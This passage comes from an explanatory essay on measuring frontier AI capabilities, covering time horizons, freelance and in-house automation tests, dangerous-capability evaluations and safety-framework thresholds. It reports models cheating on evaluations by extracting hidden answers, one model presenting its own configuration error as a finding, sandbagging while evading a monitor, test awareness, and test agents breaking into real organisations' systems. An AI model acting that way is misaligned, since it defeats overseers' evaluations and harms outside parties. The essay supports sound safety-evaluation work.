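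METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for any other success rate p:

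horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β (beta) describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At an 80% success rate, the expression in brackets is 1/4. With β = 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with β = 0.5 it would be a sixteenth.

The forum post *tdko's Shortform* reported that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. The 50% horizon had grown more than sixfold, but the 80% horizon had grown only two and a half times. A comment on *METR time horizons now 10x year* called this divergence "pretty weird" because the two had previously risen together.

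If an AI had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, as in the O-ring model with equally reliable steps, its 80% horizon would be about 32% of its 50% horizon. That would have been 44 minutes for GPT-5 and 4 hours 40 minutes for Opus 4.6, far longer than the 80% horizons METR found. The models failed at short tasks more often than their success at long ones would suggest. One explanation is that their abilities were uneven, so some short tasks contained a step the model was bad at, while some long tasks didn't.

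There are other possible explanations. If METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are noisy, the curve will be flatter and the gap between the horizons wider. METR also changed its tests between the two measurements and corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March, so the exact ratio for Opus 4.6 is not reliable.

More recent models have longer horizons. According to gentic.news, Claude Mythos had reached an 80% horizon of three to four hours by late May 2026, which leading forecasters had not expected until the end of the year. The 50% horizon, the headline number, has become harder to measure because METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% horizon can still grow before it reaches that limit.

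To find out whether an AI is human-level, testers would have to compare its success rate with that of people who had the same time and tools. A time horizon doesn't show this, since experts fail at long tasks too.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete jobs. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected 240 projects in 23 fields, mostly from online freelance platforms. A human professional had already completed each one. The AI receives the original brief and any accompanying files. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes how human raters then compare the AI's work with the professional's. The AI gets credit only for a finished project of professional quality.

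The best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in late 2025. The top result was still below 5% in mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. GPT-6 Astra and several other stronger models have appeared since, so the current figure may well be higher.

GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects. It scored 57% on the ten-domain test, and graders had judged its work at least as good as a professional's on 39% of GDPval's tasks. Its coherence score of 24% is closer to 1.7% than the plain average of 57% is, but neither score would have predicted the project result well.

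The O-ring model shows how an AI could do so badly on whole projects and so well elsewhere. If a project had 20 independent parts and the AI did each one acceptably 82% of the time, every part would be acceptable in about 2% of projects. A person who took over the difficult parts might still find the AI very useful, but the index doesn't measure that.

However, the reasons for failure suggest that this is only part of the explanation. About 46% of the failures involved work below professional quality, and about 36% involved incomplete work. A missing file may be a single weak step that a person could fix in minutes. Poor quality throughout a design is harder to fix by handing one step to the freelancer, who might do better to start again.

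Results also depend on the kind of work. On APEX-Agents, Mercor's test for bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, about 90% of the answers are text, whereas freelance projects can involve audio and images. A model that is much better at writing than at design could do well on APEX-Agents and poorly on freelance projects. The index is good evidence that AI agents could not do most freelance projects alone in mid-2026, but it doesn't show how well they would do work that is mostly writing.

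### Epoch AI's own jobs

The most recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tested whether AI could do its employees' work. Its researcher Anson Ho proposed the idea in *How close is AI to taking my job*, suggesting that people try AI on tasks they regularly do and repeat the exercise as models improve. When Ho tried it in February, AI failed every task.

In October, Epoch ran a larger version, giving six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

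In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. They nevertheless call a 65% score "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back. They also warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier requirements first.

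One of the failures shows how a single bad step can spoil good work. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output length limit for other models too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. The conclusion would have been wrong however well Astra had written it up. In general, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement.

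A small improvement in how often an AI meets each requirement can greatly increase how often it meets all of them. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and an AI meets each one 95% of the time, independently. It would meet all 20 on only 36% of tasks. If it met each one 99% of the time, it would meet all 20 on 82% of tasks, which would more than double the amount of work that Epoch could use without corrections. Still, employees' drafts get sent back too, and a new employee's first attempt might not meet every requirement either.

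Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. A model can therefore lead on a broad measure of ability and still not be good enough to do these jobs unsupervised.

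Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work, which is the division of labour that Coey describes. It dropped this task from the October test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, so the 65% leaves out a task on which AI had become good enough. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, scores on the remaining ones could stay low while AI takes over more of the work.

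## Searching for dangerous abilities

Sceptics about AGI and safety testers both search for a worst case. The sceptic looks for one task that an AI fails, so the worst case is the AI's poorest performance. The safety tester looks for one harmful task that the AI can do, so the worst case is its best performance at something dangerous. If both examined System B, the sceptic would report its score of 20 and the safety tester its score of 180.

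A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Morris and colleagues point out that the leading labs' safety frameworks focus on unusually strong individual abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, whereas a model's level of AGI depends on its weakest abilities. A model can therefore fall short of AGI and still be too dangerous to release without safeguards.

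Safety testers also have reasons to track a model's weakest abilities. Morris and colleagues note that a complex attack takes several skills at once, so a rise in a model's general level makes dangerous spikes in ability more likely. They also suggest that a very uneven model may be less likely to escape human control, because it would need people to fill its gaps. This does little to reduce the risk of misuse, since the person misusing the model can fill those gaps. A weakness can even make a strength more dangerous, as in Coey's example of a model that is good at explaining bioweapons and bad at judging people's intentions.

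### From a harm to a score

Testers first specify the harm they are concerned about. In biology, for example, OpenAI asks whether a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. A successful direct test would create the threat, so testers use safer proxy tasks that require some of the same skills. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, the company expects laboratory skill to be one of a novice's main obstacles, especially the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down, so it asks models to work out what went wrong in experiments. If OpenAI is wrong about this obstacle, the scores will be a poor guide to the danger.

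The next step is elicitation. Testers can give the model a better harness, further training, more tools, more time or more attempts. They often use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse requests.

Testers then need something to compare the result with, such as a human baseline or a control group. For its baseline, OpenAI mostly uses the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned novices to work either with language models or with only the internet, and had both groups attempt five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Without a control group, testers might credit a model with help that novices could have found online.

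Finally, testers add a margin for what they may have missed. For example, Astra refuses many questions about biology, so OpenAI reports a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, whereas GDPx counts refusals as failures.

| Test of laboratory know-how | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct | Expert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
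| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The margin changes the result on the multiple-choice test, where Astra's raw score is below the expert level but its score with refusals counted as correct is above it. The expert level on that test is also unusually demanding because it is the score of the experts' most common answers, so it represents a panel rather than an individual. The expert level for unpublished procedures comes from only 12 experts.

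### Ruling in and ruling out

A test can rule a dangerous ability in by showing that it is present, or rule it out by giving grounds for thinking that it is absent. Ruling in is easier. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of them, so it built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Having seen Astra find unknown flaws, OpenAI no longer needed a proxy for that ability.

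To rule out an ability, testers have to argue that nobody else would get a better result with a different harness, budget or training method. OpenAI calls its own results "a lower bound on potential capabilities". If Legg's searchers found no failures, they would similarly have to argue that nobody else would find one.

Ruling in and ruling out also call for different proxies. A success is most convincing when the proxy is at least as hard as the harm itself, while a failure is most convincing when the proxy is easier, since a model that fails the easy version will probably fail the hard one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude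 Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. If Mythos Preview had failed, the lack of defenders would have made the failure more reassuring.

But a model can fail an easy proxy for a reason unrelated to the dangerous ability. Mythos Preview didn't complete AISI's other network, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the attempt revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model later completed both networks, so it would have been premature to relax because of the April failure.

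Sometimes testers can neither establish that a model has a dangerous ability nor rule it out. With refusals counted as correct, Astra passed the expert level on three of OpenAI's four laboratory tests, but answering questions about experiments doesn't show that it could help a novice carry them out. OpenAI treats Astra as having the ability as a precaution, and says that studies of novices in laboratories may change its conclusion. It ruled out a more severe level of biological ability because Astra missed the threshold on all four tests for it. OpenAI chose the threshold for three of those tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that the choice is difficult.

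### One success in a hundred attempts

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a harmful task on each independent attempt. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is 87%, compared with only 18% for ten attempts. A tester who tried ten times would probably see only failures and might wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task.

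Even after testers fail many times in a row, someone else may still succeed. The 3/<i>n</i> limit for random samples also applies here, so after 100 straight failures testers can be 95% confident only that the chance of success is below about 3% per attempt. At 3%, someone else who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this person's chance of succeeding at least once was below 5%, testers would need almost 6,000 straight failures. In general, this standard requires testers to make about 58 times as many attempts as the person they are worried about.

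Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a team that ran only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail.

Repetition helps less when attempts are not independent. An average success rate of 2% over 50 tasks could mean that the model always completes one task and never completes the other 49, however often it tries. Repetition also requires a way to recognise success, which is easy when the task is to break a program but much harder when the answer is a laboratory procedure.

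Failed attempts can also get the attacker caught. If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the attacker caught and stopped, then the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is about 29%, even if they are willing to keep trying indefinitely.

### How long to let the model work

Testers also have to decide how much computing a model may use before they stop it. They measure this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes what happened when the institute raised the limit:

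- Models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.
- No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.
- For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about two hours to about 14.

If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, testers have found a lower bound on its ability. More computing doesn't always help. On a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. More computing seems to help most when a model can check its own work, as with code. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually scored higher with large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A budget that was adequate for last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's.

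A large budget won't reveal the limit of a model's abilities if the tasks are too easy. In May 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even with the small budget. The longest would take a person 12 hours, so the tests couldn't show how the models would do on a task that takes a person a week. METR has a similar problem with tests of whether AI can do AI research. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

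### OpenAI tries to make its own model dangerous

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and its developer has no good way to add protection afterwards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore says that tests of such a model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly change it. OpenAI's researchers tried some of these changes before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025.

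In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend more than $1 million on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss for biology, using specialist data and a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, using 264 practice hacking challenges. They then compared both versions with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged below its threshold for stronger protection.

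The training raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. But it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by one point, and remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The training made little difference in cybersecurity. The improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the results and concluded that even the modified model was below the threshold.

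Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. They thought a well-resourced attacker might make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

Training the model to do harm is a much stronger test than checking whether the released version refuses. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may not have reached the model's maximum ability, because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They were also limited to the methods of 2025, and attackers can use the model with any methods invented later.

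The researchers also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to the danger from models that people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model already did about as well. But Wallace and colleagues warn against considering only this added risk. If ten releases in a row each score three points higher than the last, each one looks harmless compared with the one before, but together they add 30 points.

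Open models have also become more capable since then. In July 2026 AISI reported that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Still, a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model may not have long before people can download an open model with the same ability.

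### How much a novice gains

A model's own score doesn't show how much it helps the people who use it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology questions and coding tasks, allowing some to use language models and others only the ordinary internet. Access to the models a little more than tripled accuracy, from about 5% to just over 17%. The study calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

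The gain depended heavily on the task. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. On a test that required long answers about virology, novices scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testers who had used only the virology test would have concluded that AI doesn't help novices, and those who had used only the coding task would have greatly overestimated how much it helps. All the work was on a computer, so the results can't show how much AI would help a novice in a laboratory.

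An average can also hide large gains by the few people who matter most. If AI enabled one novice in 50 to do something dangerous and did nothing for the rest, the group's success rate would rise by only two percentage points, which a small study could easily miss.

### Cheating and holding back

A model that cheats can look more capable than it is. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and its staff read the records of each published test to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the results.

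In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how testers treat those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
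| Discard the attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. In a safety test, it isn't obvious that cheating should count as failure. A model that gets hold of the answer has shown some skill at getting around restrictions, even though it hasn't shown that it can write the software.

METR still did not believe that Sol would make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI's abilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR (2026) was also uncertain about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. These conclusions are informed judgements rather than measurements, and they can differ from the developer's. In its *Review of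 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A model could also deliberately perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this only in tests, it would have to recognise them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra's written reasoning and found that the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo was testing for misbehaviour, and a model that recognises such a test may behave better than usual, so Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour it found weak evidence about the model's alignment. In a test of ability, awareness alone matters less, because a model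 that recognises the test may still perform as well as it can.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could deliberately underperform without getting caught. When told to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitoring program checked its reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed covertly. But Astra was following instructions, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), so the experiment is not evidence that it underperforms on its own initiative.

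A negative result is weaker evidence when sandbagging is more likely. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that their test would reveal it 90% of the time if the model tried its best. If the model fails and sandbagging is ruled out, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 2%. If a model with the ability had a 10% chance of holding back undetected, the figure would be about 5%, and with a 50% chance it would be about 12%. The test would still be some evidence that the ability is absent, but not enough to justify ignoring a severe harm.

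Testers can look for suspicious gaps between related skills. If a model writes excellent software but fails simple security problems, it may be holding back. Jaggedness makes such gaps harder to interpret, because AI models often have strange weaknesses even when they aren't holding back. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, since OpenAI noticed the misbehaviour and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

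### Whether the ceiling overstates the risk

One can object that maximum elicitation measures a danger that ordinary use doesn't pose, since almost nobody who asks a chatbot about chemistry has a specially trained version of the model or $1 million to spend on computing. Testers may also combine several cautious assumptions, such as removing the safeguards, allowing a huge budget and counting every refusal as a correct answer, and so assess a model that few people could ever use. If a developer restricts its model on that basis, biologists and security engineers lose a useful tool.

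Testing a model under such conditions can be dangerous. AISI gives models access to the internet and switches off some of their safety filters. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems during a routine cyber test. AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI has since changed its test security. Testers who want to find the limit of a model's abilities have to contain the model before they know how capable it is.

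Defenders of maximum elicitation reply that misusers differ from average users because they can choose whichever method works best and may need only one success. The best methods also tend to get cheaper. AISI points out that as the price of a token falls, more people can afford to use abilities that were once prohibitively expensive. Testers who made only an ordinary effort would miss what a determined attacker could do, even if they learned what careless users might do by accident.

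This is a good reason to search for the ceiling, but not everyone can necessarily reach it. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing at both ends of the budget range, because large budgets indicate what well-resourced attackers could achieve and small ones indicate how accessible misuse is. Relatively few groups could afford to spend $1 million to get a model to do something dangerous, but millions of people could afford to spend $100. The model would need different protection in these two cases, even though its ceiling is the same.

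## Where safety frameworks and laws draw their lines

Each of the leading AI companies has published a safety framework that lists capability thresholds, set in advance, for abilities that would call for more protection. Each threshold has a trigger, the finding that puts its requirements into effect. The thresholds name particular dangers or milestones, such as automated AI research, instead of AGI. But a company still has to decide how much of a job a model must be able to do, and how well, so it faces the same choice between worst case and average case.

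### What the companies measure

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI was still applying version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September 2026. That framework has two levels for each danger. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from September 2025.

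| Framework | Automated AI research | One misuse risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or AI helps to "double the rate of progress" | Models can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons |
| OpenAI, Critical level | "A superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets |
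| Google DeepMind | A model could do the work of any AI research team at Google at similar cost; a separate threshold covers a substantial speed-up of AI progress | A model gives enough help with major cyberattacks to add to severe harm |

The misuse thresholds measure a single dangerous ability, so a model can cross one while failing at nearly everything else. If the dangerous task has several steps, a model's weakness at one of them can still matter. For new kinds of biological weapon, for example, Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could use a model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, all the way from design to release. But the team's members can do some of the steps the model does badly.

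The thresholds for replacing researchers cover the whole job. Anthropic's version requires models to replace all its research staff at no more than five times the cost. If the models excelled at writing code and analysing results but couldn't tell which experiments were worth running, Anthropic would still need some of its researchers, and this part of the threshold would not be met. This requirement works like the adversarial standard, but applies only to the tasks that make up AI research.

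Anthropic and OpenAI both include a second way to meet the threshold, by speeding up research, so one missing skill doesn't necessarily keep AI from meeting it. A speed-up averages over tasks and measures what people and AI achieve together, so people can keep doing the work that AI does badly.

### How much faster is fast enough

Anthropic's threshold of doubling the rate of progress is more demanding than it sounds. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of the methods that use it each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only tripled, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years. Anthropic is therefore right to warn that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the threshold.

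One slow task can also limit a speed-up. Suppose researchers' time is the only thing holding back progress, and AI makes some share *s* of their work instantaneous but doesn't help with the rest. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. To double the speed, AI has to take on 50% of the work, and to reach OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, it has to take on 80%. If choosing experiments takes a quarter of researchers' time and AI can't help with it, research can go at most four times as fast, however good AI gets at everything else.

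The thresholds are far apart, as System B shows if its scores are treated as working speeds. B works at 180, 160, 150, 120 and 20 on five tasks, and people work at 100 on each. If each task normally takes people a fifth of their time, and B does the first four while people do the last, the team works about 36% faster than people alone. B's mean score of 126 is above human level, but this speed-up is well short of a doubling.

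The companies also differ on when they count a speed-up. OpenAI counts one only after it has lasted for several months, and describes it as a "lagging indicator". After three months at five times the 2024 pace, AI would already have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Anthropic can act sooner because it also counts a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

OpenAI's "leading indicator", the superhuman research scientist, is meant to give earlier warning. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never explains how such an agent would differ from models that are already superhuman at narrow tasks. It adds that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber abilities but not for self-improvement, and argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed the line. METR has since examined whether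 GPT-5.6 Sol could automate AI research, but under OpenAI's framework an internal advisory group still makes the recommendation and the company's leaders decide.

### How OpenAI decided about Astra

The most prominent recent threshold decision concerned GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks. It followed a dispute about an incident in July, when AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 only as High. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked.

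The wording of the threshold partly supports OpenAI. To meet one of its two conditions, a model must be able to exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, and a single break-in doesn't show that it can. But the threshold is hard to call cautious if a model can attack a real company without reaching it.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Because of this uncertainty, it tightened security, paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

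Twenty-five days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had the ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when experts directed the model at a well-protected browser and operating system, it built a chain of exploits that could run commands on a computer as soon as its browser opened a particular file. Astra also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. It had earlier discovered unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine.

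The published examples cover only a few systems, so OpenAI relied partly on judgement to conclude that they supported "many". It had good reason not to wait for more examples, since browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software.

The framework also says that OpenAI will halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But some work on Astra continued under stricter controls while OpenAI developed the safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that the new safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI made both judgments itself, using a threshold it had also set.

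### Generality and computing power in law

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. California requires the largest developers to publish their own frameworks, including the thresholds they use, but it doesn't tell them what those thresholds should be.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal test of generality. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Like the typical-performance standard, this definition concerns breadth and tolerates failures, but it is far easier to meet because the model doesn't have to match people. Chatbots met it years before anyone at OpenAI spoke of an AGI era.

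To make the definition easier to apply, the European Commission's guidelines usually count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. The Act places stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue that it isn't.

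A limit on computing power is useful because a developer can calculate how much training will use before it starts, and can't lower the figure by having the model fail a test. But computing power doesn't measure the floor or the ceiling of a model's abilities, and is only a weak indicator of them. Better methods can make a small model more dangerous than an older, larger one, and a better harness can raise a model's abilities after training.

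Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign must define risk levels by particular abilities of their models. They must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. As in California, developers set most of the thresholds themselves.

In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published the same day, mainly covers models that OpenAI has released to others. It also covers some internal uses, because a model that evades oversight could do harm before its release.

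### The AGI clause

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft used to make payments depend on whether AGI had arrived. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until a panel of independent experts verified OpenAI's declaration of AGI. The announcement didn't say which definition the panel would use, so the experts might have had to choose between an average-case standard and a worst-case one, with billions of dollars depending on their choice.

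The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, and Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Brockman's remark in September that "we're there" therefore didn't change how long the payments would last.

### Two proposals from November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The wait would apply to the use of AI in research, whether or not the model could replace a whole research team, so it could cover a model with serious weaknesses.

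Such a wait would make more difference as research gets faster. Suppose it adds the full 90 days, about 13 weeks, to the time needed to build each generation of models. A generation that takes 20 weeks would then take 33, about two-thirds longer. If AI had already cut that time to four weeks, the wait would raise it to 17, more than four times as long. But lawmakers would have to define "much stronger", which could mean a higher average, a higher ceiling or just greater skill at AI research.

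OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, 30 November) proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going beyond each threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the first threshold and the evidence needed to pass the first safety check are still unspecified. That check would cover how well people can monitor a model.

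OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Because perplexity is an average, it could easily miss one dangerous skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 comes from texts about a dangerous specialty, and that a new model's perplexity on those texts falls from 20 to 2. The overall figure would fall only from 8 to about 7.998, so the other tests would have to detect the danger.

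In *People must remain in control of the future*, the philosopher and education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) calls the plan a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is harsh, since a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could be a real limit, but a company can't break a rule until someone has defined its threshold.

### Why a worst-case trigger warns late

Whether a safety rule applies to System B can depend on which score triggers it. Suppose that B's first task, on which it scores 180, is breaking into computer networks, and that a rule takes effect at a score of 100. A rule based on that ability already applies to B, as does one based on B's mean score of 126. A rule based on B's lowest score doesn't yet apply, because B scores only 20 on task 5.

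The delay depends on how quickly B improves. If every score doubles each year, the three rules take effect at very different times.

| Rule takes effect when | Time | Best score then | Mean then | Lowest score then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dangerous ability reaches 100 | 10 months ago | 100 | 70 | 11 |
| The mean reaches 100 | 4 months ago | 143 | 100 | 16 |
| The lowest score reaches 100 | 28 months from now | 900 | 630 | 100 |

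The rule based on the lowest score takes effect more than three years after the one based on the dangerous ability. By then B is nine times as good as people at breaking into networks.

Coey argues that worst-case performance is a lagging indicator. He observes that every model so far has made basic mistakes somewhere, so people who judge AI by its weakest results see slow progress while the best results keep improving. He considers a worst-case standard for AI "closer to the opposite of caution", although worst-case reasoning is cautious in many other settings. Statisticians, for example, may choose the method whose worst possible error is smallest.

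Whether a strict test is cautious depends on what happens when the AI passes it. A strict test protects people if passing gives the AI permission to do something, such as drive a car alone, but it delays the warning if passing is meant to set off an alarm. Someone who says we needn't worry yet because AI still can't count the spokes of a wheel is using a strict test as an alarm.

The delay could be shorter than in the table. If B's weak skill quadrupled each year while the others doubled, its lowest score would reach 100 in 14 months, when the mean would be about 293. The two Gemini models that Morris and colleagues compared became less uneven mostly because the weaker skill caught up. A rule could also shorten the delay by relying on a forecast. If it applied two years before B's lowest score was due to reach 100, it would take effect four months from now, which is still later than the other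 two.

Legg and Chollet proposed the adversarial standard as a way to recognise AGI, not as a way to decide when safety precautions are needed. Coey's argument is compatible with using the standard to recognise AGI, and counts only against delaying precautions until AI meets it.

### What early triggers cost

B would have triggered a rule based on the average fairly early, but such a rule can fail badly with a less capable system. An AI that scores 200 at breaking into networks, twice the human level, and 25 at each of four other tasks has a mean of only 60, which is below human level. Of the three rules, it would trigger only the one based on the dangerous ability.

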